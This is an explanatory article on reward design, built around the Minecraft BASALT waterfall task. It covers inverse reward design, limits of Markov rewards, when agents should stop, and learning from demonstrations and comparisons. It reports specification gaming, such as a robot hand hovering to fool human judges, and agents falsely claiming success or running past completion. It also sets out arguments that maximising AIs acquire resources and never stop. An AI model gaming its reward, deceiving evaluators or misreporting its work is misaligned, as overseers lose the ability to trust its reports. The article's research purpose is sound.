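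Patching the reward function corrects the cases the programmer has noticed but may change how many others rank. Training then searches for whatever the function scores highest. The agent may miss good waterfalls that the function undervalues, but if the function greatly overvalues something bad, the agent has an incentive to produce it.

Krakovna and colleagues describe a task whose full list of requirements looks short. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to leave out one of these requirements. Krakovna and colleagues add that a stronger learning algorithm may find an intricate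 loophole that a weaker one would miss, so a reward that has worked for years can fail with a better agent.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* supports this with a theorem. A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's expected total while lowering the true reward's. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable, apart from trivial cases such as a reward that is constant or a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because both totals are linear in how often the agent visits each situation, and if two linear functions don't point the same way, some small change raises one and lowers the other.

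The theorem guarantees only that a harmful change exists. Training may never find it, and for a finite set of policies there are always non-trivial proxies that can't be hacked in this sense. So a programmer can't make the waterfall reward safe against every policy by patching it, but might get it to work for the agents at hand.

In practice, people design rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight research teams described how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had worked this way, adjusting the formula until the car learned to drive satisfactorily. This can work, but only because somebody watches the car and decides what is satisfactory, so the formula records some of that person's judgement but doesn't replace it.

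Language models can now do much of the patching. A model writes the reward as code, a learning algorithm trains an agent on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested several such methods, including on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two people who rated the videos found all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place, scored about as well.

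The study is small, with only two raters, both of them authors, though most people could tell hopping backwards from walking. Across the tasks, the raters agreed more about whether a robot had achieved its task (a correlation of 0.83) than about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). People would probably also find it easier to agree on a waterfall's completion condition than on its quality.

Automatic patching also needs a way to detect a bad reward. Wang and colleagues' system flags a reward as possibly bad when the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds in fewer than 20% of its attempts. On DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal, the revised rewards raised success to 97.6%, from 2.3% with the puzzle's own reward alone. It is less clear how much of this gain came from revision, because the improvement over first drafts with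 the same guidance was not statistically reliable.

A programmer with access to the block records could check the waterfall for completion in the same way, after deciding what counts as a waterfall. There is no success rate for beauty, so a person or another model would have to judge it from the pictures.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed another way to use an imperfect reward. The agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. Shah and colleagues drew on this idea when explaining BASALT, arguing that the basic trouble with reward functions is that agents treat them as the "single source of truth".

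The method starts with a model of the author:

P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · w·φ(w′, M))

Here w is the weights the author truly places on features of the result, such as the height of a waterfall, and w′ is the weights the author wrote down. M is the environment the author had in mind. φ(w′, M) gives the average features of what an agent does in M when it follows w′, so w·φ(w′, M) measures how good that behaviour is by the author's true standard. β represents the author's skill at designing rewards. The formula assumes people tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they have in mind.

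The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ(w′, M)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the agent's initial belief about the true weights, and Z(w) adds up the exponential term over all the rewards the author might have written. Without Z(w), the agent would favour any weights that give every behaviour a high reward.

Suppose the programmer wrote the sum-of-heights reward for agents that had one bucket and could make only one column of water. The agent might guess that the programmer would welcome extra columns, or that the programmer would want to subtract 20 points for each column after the first. No agent in that environment makes an extra column, so the written reward fits both guesses equally well, and the agent remains as unsure between them as it was at the start.

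If the agent now gets a second bucket, the flooded cliff scores 450 points under the first guess and 450 − 29 × 20 = −130 under the other. The single fall scores 24 under both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine the inference with cautious planning, in which the agent picks the plan with the best worst-case score, so here it would make the single fall.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wrote a reward for maps that contained only dirt, grass and a target, and the agent had to cross maps that also contained lava. An agent that followed the reward literally would go straight through lava to reach the target. Agents using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava in the simple versions of the test, but did less well when a classifier that had never seen lava first sorted the terrain into familiar types.

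The cautious agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and the waterfall agent would likewise refuse to make a lovely pair of falls. The method also works only if the candidate rewards include something close to the true one. The waterfall agent could guard against extra columns because they were on its list of features, but by Sibley's argument no such list guarantees beauty.

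### Does a suitable reward function exist?

People often confuse three claims about tasks like the waterfall: that no suitable reward function exists, that nobody can write one by hand, and that no program can learn one. The failures above don't rule out a perfect reward function that the programmer never found.

There is a simple argument that a reward function for the waterfall does exist. An attempt lasts at most 6,000 steps, so the number of possible attempts is finite. If the person who wants the waterfall could give every attempt a mark, a table of those marks would define a reward function that gives zero until the end and then gives the mark. The function would exist even though nobody could fill in the table, since even with only ten possible actions at each step there are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ sequences of actions.

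Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a more general version. They start from preferences over histories, which are complete records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. The preferences must satisfy four conditions:

1. The person can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
2. The preferences don't run in circles.
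3. Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't reverse the preference between them.
4. If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Every history h then has a utility u(h), and the reward for a step t after h can be u(h followed by t) − u(h). Over an attempt, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole. But each reward depends on everything that has happened so far, so an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

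Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation, the action and sometimes the next situation. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They defined a task in three ways:

| Definition of a task | Waterfall example |
|---|---|
| A set of acceptable policies | Any policy that makes a waterfall and photographs it is acceptable, and no other policy is |
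| A partial ordering of policies | Policies that make grand waterfalls beat those that make trickles, which beat those that dig up the mountain |
| A partial ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions | This attempt is better than that one |

A partial ordering may leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses a task if the totals it gives agree with the set or ordering. Abel and colleagues proved that under each definition, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

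One of their examples has two states and two actions, and accepts only policies that choose a different action in each state. In a waterfall version, the agent first pours its water from the left or right side of a ravine, and then takes its picture from the left or right. The picture is good only from the opposite side. Suppose that the recorded state contains only the stage the agent has reached. Let pₗ and pᵣ be the rewards for pouring on the left and right, and cₗ and cᵣ those for taking the picture there. The totals are:

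- Opposite sides: pₗ + cᵣ and pᵣ + cₗ
- Same side: pₗ + cₗ and pᵣ + cᵣ

Each pair adds up to pₗ + pᵣ + cₗ + cᵣ. The two good policies therefore can't both beat the two bad ones, whatever numbers the programmer chooses. Discounting the second reward doesn't change this, because it shrinks cₗ and cᵣ by the same factor.

The programmer can fix this by including more information in the state. If the state includes where the water is, the programmer can give 1 point for a picture from the opposite side and 0 otherwise. Abel and colleagues' other simple example, always moving in the same direction across a grid, is impossible to express when the state is only the agent's position, but easy once the state includes the previous direction.

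Abel and colleagues found such impossible cases in nearly all the settings they tried. They drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. They also found that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Even if a waterfall reward suits one mountain, there might therefore be no single reward that suits every test seed, unless the state distinguishes the mountains.

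The waterfall task needs some memory, since the last frame alone may not show whether the agent made the waterfall or found it. A reward machine adds that memory. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a finite-state machine that changes state when certain events occur and gives rewards for those changes. The waterfall machine would start in one state and move to a second when the agent's own water first falls over an edge. It would give 1 point for a picture of that waterfall only from the second state. The reward is Markov again if the situation includes the machine's state.

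*RM-VLM* builds such machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, so a person may not have to write one. But the machine depends on a list of events that a program can recognise. That list could easily include "the agent's water is falling", but adding "the waterfall is beautiful" would bring back the original problem.

Memory also doesn't help if the person can't compare some outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single number can represent a goal only if all outcomes are comparable. If a person can't rank a grand waterfall against a delicate one, a reward function still has to score one higher or give both the same score.

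For a finite set of attempts, though, one can always extend a partial ordering to a complete ranking without contradicting it. A reward function based on that ranking matches every comparison the person is willing to make, but also adds some they never endorsed. Whether the reward function is suitable depends on how much those additions matter. If the person would be glad to have either of two waterfalls, the agent can safely choose one.

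### What the waterfall shows about writing and learning rewards

The waterfall example supports the claim that nobody can write a suitable reward by hand, but mainly when the reward has to measure quality. A programmer could use the game's records to write a decent test for completion, such as whether the agent's water falls at least three blocks. Shah and colleagues chose tasks for which reward functions were "too hard to write down", which leaves open whether such functions exist.

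This is a practical claim that nobody has proved. A patient programmer might still write a long formula whose highest-scoring waterfalls stay attractive even after an agent has searched for them for millions of steps.

Some reward functions are easy to write but useless here. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that if one already knows the desired policy, and it always takes the same action in the same situation, the reward function can give +1 for that action and −1 for any other. A programmer who knew such a policy for building a beautiful waterfall would already have an agent that could build one, and would not need the reward function.

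Rewards are hard to write, which is one reason to try learning them instead, usually from human judgements of the results. Learned rewards already exist for Minecraft. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, illustrates how one of them, MineCLIP, can help train an agent to play. MineCLIP is a network that scores how well a video matches a piece of text.

NotYourRL, the BASALT team that came third in 2021, also learned a reward for the waterfall by training a network to predict which of two video clips was better. The team ran short of time, so it generated the labels by rule instead of asking people. The rules ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above a random player's, and later clips above earlier ones. Shah and colleagues report that the network predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks but did not visibly improve the agent, and the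 team left it out of its final entry.

That result is weak evidence about whether a program could learn what makes a waterfall beautiful, because none of the labels depended on beauty. A network could predict them by recognising how people move. Shah and colleagues thought real human feedback would probably have helped.

Human judgements can also cause problems. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object while people judged it by video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

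## Deciding when the agent should stop

In BASALT, the agent decides when its waterfall is finished and ends the attempt by pressing Escape. It can do so whether or not there is a waterfall on the screen, and AIcrowd told competitors in 2021 that an agent could end its attempt at any point. Pressing Escape is final, so an agent that does it too early can't go back for a better picture. If the agent never presses it, the attempt continues until the 6,000th step.

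### What the human recordings count as success

Milani and colleagues used the same signal to sort the human demonstrations. They counted a demonstration as a success if the player ended it by hand instead of dying or running out of time. By this rule, players succeeded in 98% of episodes for the waterfall task, 95% for the animal pen, 93% for the cave and 92% for the house.

These percentages are based on the players' own judgment that they had finished. They were probably right in most cases, since they knew Minecraft well and the organisers paid them by the hour, so they gained nothing by leaving early. But the organisers did not watch the whole dataset, and a player who made an ugly waterfall and pressed Escape still counts as a success.

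The rule can wrongly accept or reject an episode. One cave episode ended in under two seconds, probably because the player hit the key by mistake, but it still counts as a success. Another lasted under three seconds and was a real success, because the player found a cave almost at once.

In 67 other cave episodes, the player found a cave but then explored it, left and looked for more, although the instructions were to quit once inside one. The 67 files share a name prefix, so they may all come from one person who understood the task differently. These episodes make up about 1% of the cave episodes but roughly a sixth of those that the rule counts as failures, even though the player found a cave in each, as the organisers had asked.

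The player who stared at a finished waterfall for three minutes was one of several who did so. They also count as failures, but only because they didn't press the key. A BASALT judge watching such a video would have to agree that it ended with the player looking at a waterfall they had built.

### How the BASALT agents learned to stop

An agent that learns by copying people sees very few examples of stopping. The average waterfall demonstration lasts 84 seconds, or 1,680 steps, and the player ends the episode at only one of them. Suppose an agent learns this frequency and nothing else, so that it presses Escape with probability 1/1,680 at every step, whatever is on the screen. The chance that it is still going after n steps is

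(1 − 1/1,680)ⁿ

The chance that an attempt is still running is about 79% after 20 seconds and 37% after 84 seconds. About one attempt in five would therefore end within 20 seconds, probably before the agent had reached a ledge. A better imitator would press Escape more often when it saw a waterfall, but even a tiny chance per step of pressing it by mistake adds up over thousands of steps.

Obsidian, the team that came second in 2021, trained its agent to imitate the demonstrations and found that it tended to end episodes early. The team therefore let the agent stop only when its probability of stopping was above a set threshold. With a threshold of one half, for example, a 1 in 1,680 chance of stopping would never end an episode. However, an agent whose probability of stopping never rose above the threshold would never stop.

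Obsidian's agent also had a memory, which Shah and colleagues report enabled it to stay near the waterfall and end the episode after placing the water, when it might otherwise have moved away. They describe this as a significant difference between success and failure on the task. But stopping at the right time was not enough to win, and Obsidian finished far behind KAIROS on the waterfall.

KAIROS hand-wrote a stopping rule for the cave task. Its agent ended the attempt when an image classifier, trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images, was confident that the agent was inside a cave. This ties stopping directly to the completion condition, and it suits the cave task because people can label pictures of caves.

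In 2022 the third-placed team, voggite, used a similar cue for the waterfall. According to Milani and colleagues, pouring the water was the agent's signal to start climbing down the mountain to photograph the waterfall. With this cue the agent can tell when to stop building, but it still needs a way to decide when its view is good enough.

### How long to look for a better view

If looking for a better view uses no time or other resources, continuing never seems worse than stopping, because the agent might find a better view and can always return to the best one so far. If each look does use resources, continuing can be worse than stopping.

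Suppose the agent has built its waterfall and is looking for a place to photograph it. Each place has a score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and walking to a new one costs c points. If the best place so far scores b, the expected gain from trying one more is

(100 − b)²/200

The new place beats the old one with probability (100 − b)/100, and when it does, it is better by (100 − b)/2 on average. The expected gain is the product of the two, (100 − b)²/200, and the agent should continue as long as this is larger than c.

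| Cost of each look (points) | Stop at the first place that scores | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 50 |
| 0 | 100 | No limit |

The waterfall task doesn't specify how many seconds of searching a slightly better view is worth. Judges did compare how efficiently the players moved, so they might mark down an agent for wandering. The five-minute limit is a crude way to end the search, because an agent that aimed only for the best picture would keep looking until it had just enough time left to walk back to the best place it had found.

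In practice the agent has only an estimate of how good a view is. Suppose the estimate is right half the time and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 100. A place with an estimate of 90 then has a true score of 70 on average, halfway between 90 and the overall average of 50. This halves the expected gain from another look, so if 2 points are deducted for each look, the agent should stop at an estimate of about 72, instead of the 80 that would apply if estimates were always right.

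An agent that trusts its estimates will keep searching until one reaches 80. On average, it stops at an estimate of 90 and gets a picture worth 70. The extra searching leaves it only about one point worse off overall, but it overestimates its own picture by 20 points. The estimates are unbiased in general, but the agent stops when one is high, and high estimates are more likely to be too high.

### Good enough, and the cauldron

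Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist, doubted that people make calculations like these. In the 1950s he argued that they usually lack the information and computing power to find the best option, so they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets this standard. Simon called this satisficing. People raise the standard if good options turn out to be common and lower it if they are scarce.

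Someone who wants a waterfall could tell the agent to stop at the first view that is as good as the one in an example video. They wouldn't need to know how many views there are or decide how much the agent's time is worth. But the agent would still have to judge whether its view was as good as the example.

The problem may remain even if the goal is simply to make a waterfall, however ugly. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued a similar point using the example of an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly. If it is trying to make success as likely as possible, it always has a reason to count again, and to acquire more resources so that it can count better.

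Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made the same argument using Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom gets 1 point if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. Even when the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can raise its expected score slightly by adding more water, whereas a person doing the same job would stop.

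The same thing can happen with the waterfall. Suppose an agent has poured its water and is 99% sure it has made a waterfall. Each time it checks, it finds and repairs nine-tenths of any remaining faults. The first check raises its probability of success by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. Each gain is positive, so an agent with unlimited time and no penalty for using it would never press Escape. If each check carried a penalty of 0.001, the agent would check once and stop.

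The argument assumes an agent that maximises its expected score, has plenty of possible actions left and faces no penalty for taking them. The BASALT agents were very different, since they mostly copied people, who stop, and had a five-minute time limit. Bostrom and Soares were concerned with far more capable systems, and it is uncertain how closely such systems will resemble ideal maximisers.

Penalizing the agent for effort is the most obvious remedy, and it works in the waterfall example. But the penalty has to cover whatever people care about. A penalty for time would not stop the agent from wrecking a hillside if it could do so quickly.

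Another remedy is to make the agent satisfice, by accepting any plan with, say, at least a 95% chance of success. Bostrom objected that an extreme plan would also pass this test. The agent might settle on such a plan simply because it thought of it first.

Researchers have also proposed penalising the agent for side effects. Since the waterfall is itself a change to the landscape, the designer has to specify which changes are wanted and how heavily to penalise the rest. The agent may do nothing if the penalty is too high, or flood the valley if it is too low.

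Jessica Taylor, also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed quantilisation. The agent ranks the things a person might do in its place and picks at random from the top fraction q. If the person's expected harm would be H, the agent's is at most H/q. With q = 0.1, the agent would in effect pick at random from the best 418 or so of the 4,176 human waterfall episodes, nearly all of which end with the player stopping. The drawbacks are that ten times a small risk may still be too much, that the agent can't do much better than the best people, and that someone still has to rank the waterfalls.

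### Language-model agents that stop too early

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used frameworks for language-model agents. A framework is the software that runs a model repeatedly and carries out its requests to use tools. In 13 of them, the model's own output determines when the work ends. Depending on the framework, the model can stop by printing an agreed phrase, calling a "finish" tool or replying without using a tool. The 17 were chosen for breadth, so the count is only a rough guide to common practice.

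In one test, an agent had to raise a customer's internet speed to at least 200 megabits per second. The measured speed was 27.5, but the agent declared the task done and the software stopped.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The model Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a research project with several stages. After four turns and about 65 seconds, it reported that it had completed the first stage and was "Ready for your next instruction". It had produced a hypothesis but had not written any code or run an experiment, and it scored zero.

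The frequency of such errors varies widely with the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with actual outcomes in thousands of simulated customer-service cases. False claims of success accounted for 45–48% of failures where only the agent could make changes. In telecom cases, where the customer could also make changes, the figure was 3%. Among coding agents that explicitly stated whether they had succeeded, it was 75.8%.

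Newer models still sometimes claim success when they have failed. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested models that write code to control a robot and report at the end of each attempt whether they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2%, though each model made only 75 attempts in all.

Models can also treat a finished task as unfinished. Wang, Wang and Wu asked models to label the current stage of a task each time they wrote to the customer. After removing some stray formatting, the researchers found that GPT-6 Astra's labels were correct at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was complete. All of its errors after completion named an earlier stage. Labels from GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 were instead correct about 88% of the time after completion and at most 11.5% of the time mid-task.

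The wording of the situation also affects how often agents falsely report completion. In another experiment, the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. The models may have taken "completed" to mean that their own part was over. If so, a clearer definition of completion might prevent some of these errors.

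### Agents that run on too long

Most tests of agents give the same score to one that never turned on a lamp and one that turned it on but kept wandering round the house. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, separated the two with a test called VIGIL. The agent sees a simulated house through first-person images and has to end each episode with a report on the result. It then gets two scores:

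- W is 1 if the goal holds at the end of the episode.
- B is 1 if the goal holds and the agent has also ended the episode with a correct report.

W measures completion, so average W minus average B is the share of episodes in which the agent met the goal but failed to report it correctly. The models Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B had almost the same W, at 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL met the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it kept going, mostly by moving around, until it ran out of steps.

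Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, usually erred the other way, ending 69.9% of its episodes with a report that didn't match the state of the house. Across the ten models studied most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress.

Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. When the researchers told agents whether an object was too far away or their path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But the rate at which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points, and its B score rose by only 0.9 points. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents write a whole software project from a description, found a similar pattern across models. A "thinking" version of Qwen3 stopped too early in 49.0% of attempts. GPT-5 did so in 13.4%, but failed to finish in 84.5%.

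An agent may also need to stop because it can't complete the task. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks and then blocked their progress, for example by making the files read-only. In 98.6% of attempts, the agents had enough evidence that they needed outside help, after about 7.5 steps on average. They then used tools another 39 times on average, and in 34.0% of attempts they continued to the 80-step limit.

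The researchers then added a tool for passing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The share of attempts that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. A small drawback was that in ten attempts the agent handed over a problem that would have gone away if it had tried again, and all ten failed. Obsidian's threshold involves the same trade-off, since raising it prevents early endings but makes the agent more likely to carry on for too long.

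A program outside the model can also impose a stopping rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that small language models often recognised that search results were useless but kept searching the same source. Its proposed fix makes the agent give up on a source after a set number of useless results in a row. This draws on Abraham Wald's sequential testing, which collects observations until the evidence crosses a boundary chosen in advance. The right number depends on the source. In these experiments, a failing source always recovered after at most three failures.

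### Checks before the agent may stop

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) gives a formal definition of stopping too early. An agent has done so if

¬goalMet(last output, end requirements)

The symbol ¬ means "not". The formula is simple because all the difficulty is in goalMet, which has to determine whether the output meets the requirements.

Developers can ask another model to decide, but this worked badly in Advani's tests. On the customer-service cases, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65 at detecting false claims, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to rely on how confident the agent's closing message sounded. A much simpler program based on word frequencies scored 0.83. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) tested a separate model that chose between "finish" and "verify" whenever an agent asked to end its task. Such controllers made the agents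 more expensive to run but no more successful.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent submit a certificate that its work is complete. A fixed program then checks the certificate against a list of requirements and a log that the agent can't alter. *SHIELDA* (2025), a guide to handling errors in agents, also recommends explicit completion criteria. If it is unclear whether the agent has met them, the agent should keep working, check again or ask a supervisor.

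Like any other specification, such a list can leave things out. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents that help patients obtain medical care. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 attempts, so a check of outcomes alone would have passed them all. But in 254 of those attempts the agents broke a rule on the way, for example by acting without the patient's permission.

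A certificate for the waterfall could include the moment the agent emptied its bucket, the height of the falling water and the final frame. This would catch an agent that falsely claimed to have built a waterfall. It could also prompt an agent to press Escape once its waterfall was finished, instead of staring at it until time ran out, as some players did.

The certificate could show that the agent had followed a stopping rule, such as "try five places and return to the best one", but not that the view was scenic. A program can confirm from the log that the agent tried five places and went back to one of them, but somebody has to compare the pictures to confirm that it chose the best.

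## Conveying the goal through demonstrations, comparisons and questions

Someone who can't write down what makes a waterfall beautiful may still be able to build one, pick the better of two waterfalls, or say which of two ideas they prefer. Each gives an agent some evidence about the goal. Shah and colleagues describe such evidence as widening the "communication channel" through which people convey their intentions.

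### Copying the recordings

Behavioural cloning treats the recordings as a prediction problem. At each recorded step, a network receives the screen image o and gives every possible action a a probability π(a | o). Training adjusts the network to make the players' actions as probable as possible, by minimising

L = −Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

Here aₜ is the player's action at step t. The formula has no term for waterfalls, so the network learns only what people tend to press when the screen looks a certain way.

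The organisers trained their 2021 starter agent this way. Shah and colleagues suggest that it rarely made a waterfall because placing water is a tiny fraction of the recorded actions. Like pressing Escape, pouring may take up only one of the 1,680 steps in an average recording. A network that never predicts pouring can still be right about the other 1,679 steps, or 99.94% of them all. L gives a walking step the same weight as the pouring step, even though an agent could make a waterfall without most of the walking but not without the pour.

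If the network also can't predict from the image when to pour, an agent that always takes the most probable action will never pour, while one that samples actions according to their probabilities will pour about once every 84 seconds, wherever it is.

Small mistakes also build up. Skilled players seldom fall into streams, so an agent that falls into one has few examples of how to get out. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simplified version of Minecraft, with a model trained to imitate people building houses. After ten minutes the model had completed 41% of its house on average, against 80% for the people. Adding a planner that knew which blocks the house needed raised the figure to 75%, although the combined model was slightly worse at predicting people's individual actions. A model can therefore be better at predicting individual actions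 and still complete less of the task.

Recordings convey requirements that nobody wrote down. If no player leaves a cobblestone staircase in the picture, an agent that copies them well won't leave one either. But the agent can't tell which of the players' habits matter. If they all photograph their waterfalls from the left, the view may be better from there, or they may all have happened to turn the same way. L also gives an ugly waterfall as much weight as a beautiful one.

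### Giving the rare step more weight

The simplest remedy is to count rare actions more heavily. Milani and colleagues report that voggite, the third-placed team in 2022, weighted actions according to how often they occurred. If people pour with probability p in some situation, and each pour counts w times, the network learns the probability

p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If the network can't recognise the right moment to pour, it gives pouring a probability of 1/1,680 everywhere. A weight of 100 raises this to about 5.6%, so the agent pours roughly once every 18 steps, mostly in the wrong places. The method works better when the image helps the network recognise that moment. If people pour with probability 5% at a cliff edge and one in a million on flat ground, the same weight raises the probability to 84% at the edge and only one in 10,000 on flat ground.

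The team also wrote some rules by hand, such as one that made the agent less likely to move forward once it had started building.

Obsidian, which came second in 2021, used inverse Q-learning, a method that takes account of what each action leads to. A Q-function, Q(s, a), estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and carrying on sensibly afterwards. The method assumes that people choose actions with probability

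π(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

and fits Q to the recordings. The implied reward for a step is then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Here s′ is the situation that follows, and the sums run over all available actions b. Behavioural cloning treats a step towards a ledge like any other walking step, whereas a Q-function can give it a high value because the agent can pour the water and take its picture afterwards.

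Shah and colleagues explain that Obsidian's agent also learned from its own attempts in the game, which gave it practice at recovering from its mistakes. Training the agent's memory on longer stretches of play particularly helped with the waterfall task. The team deleted every recorded step where the player did nothing, which made pouring slightly less rare in the data but removed the moments when players stood and looked at their waterfalls.

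Inverse Q-learning infers a reward function from the recordings, so nobody has to write one, but the recordings don't fully determine it. If every player chose a high cliff, the reward could be for the height of the fall or for the view from the top. Both explain the recordings, but they would give different scores to a high cliff with a poor view.

UniTeam, which came second in 2022, copied individual recordings instead of averaging over them. Its agent used OpenAI's VPT model to turn the current situation into a list of numbers, searched the recordings for the situation with the closest numbers, and copied what the player in that recording did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds). If the closest match is a player about to pour, the agent pours too, however rare pouring is in the recordings.

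This method relies on the matched player having made a good choice and on VPT's numbers reflecting what matters. VPT may produce similar numbers for two ledges even if only one has a valley behind it. UniTeam's agent did worse than voggite's on the waterfall task.

### Writing the knowledge in by hand

The winners of both years didn't try to learn the pour from the recordings. In 2021, KAIROS had only 40 to 80 recordings per task, some of which showed players who didn't complete it. The team learned navigation from them and scripted the rest. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* lists the steps for the waterfall:

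1. Explore the mountains, using a network that copies how people move.
2. When an image classifier detects that the agent is at the top of a mountain, place extra blocks to make the waterfall taller.
3. Look down and pour the water.
4. Walk forward, away from the waterfall.
5. Turn around and take the picture.

This is the same classifier the agent used to detect when it was inside a cave. People had labelled its training images with twelve kinds of scene or with "none". One label, "good_waterfall_view", sounds as if it was meant to capture "scenic", but the team defined it as having water in view, and the five steps don't mention the label. The script relies on the agent standing some distance away and facing the waterfall to make the picture scenic.

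GoUp's winning agent of 2022 had a similar design. According to Milani and colleagues, the team noticed that every task follows the same outline: the agent walks around, finds a target and does the job. The team trained a network to recognise each target, using 250 pictures of mountain tops and 1,500 of other things for the mountain-top network. The agent made the best waterfalls of any entrant that year, although its networks were given no examples of beautiful ones.

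KAIROS also tested its agent against other kinds of player, collecting 268 comparisons from seven people. They preferred the agent to the human recordings in 70% of the direct comparisons on the waterfall, but the sample was small and the overall ratings were too close to make the ranking certain. The team attributed the result to human players not always being able or willing to do the task as described. The script may have followed the written task more closely than the recordings did. A version of the agent that explored at random also did far better on the waterfall than a purely cloned agent, which suggests that most of the advantage came from the scripted steps.

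These teams arguably solved the specification problem. They understood what the judges would want and built agents that delivered it, and any specification has to come from a person at some point. Their scripts also avoid the flooded cliffs described in the previous sections. Height is only a proxy for beauty, but the agent follows a fixed routine and doesn't search for ways to make the waterfall ever higher. If the proxy is flawed, the worst result is a dull picture.

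The teams seem to have worked out what the goal meant themselves instead of conveying it to the agent. KAIROS decided that a beautiful waterfall starts at a mountain top, gains a few blocks of height and looks best from further along. The agent has no record of the reasons, so it can't detect when they don't apply, for example on a mountain where the best view is from the side. KAIROS needed a separate script for each of the four tasks, and a user with a fifth task would need a programmer who understood it to write another. The scripts handle completion well, since it takes a definite series of actions, but they handle quality crudely.

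### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons are better suited to quality. A person watches two attempts and chooses one, without having to explain the choice or give it a number. To learn from such choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, also known as the Boltzmann model:

P(A beats B) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B)))

R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two attempts, and β is how reliably the judge prefers the higher-scoring attempt. If β is 0, the judge chooses at random.

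Suppose β is 1 and a grand waterfall scores 3, a modest one 2, and an attempt with no waterfall 0. The grand waterfall beats the modest one with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%, and beats the failed attempt 95% of the time. If β were 3, it would also beat the modest one 95% of the time.

In practice, the scores are unknown and the choices are known. If 73 of 100 judges prefer A, the gap in scores that fits best is log(73/27), or about 1. A reward model does this for attempts that nobody has compared, by using a network to compute R from the video. Training minimises

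−Σ log P(preferred attempt beats the other)

Suppose the network gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 1, but the judge prefers A. Under the model, those scores gave that choice a probability of 38%, for a loss of 0.97. If training swaps the two scores, the probability rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. After many such corrections, the network should give higher scores to whatever the judges tend to prefer, including features they couldn't have named. An agent can then train with R as its reward function.

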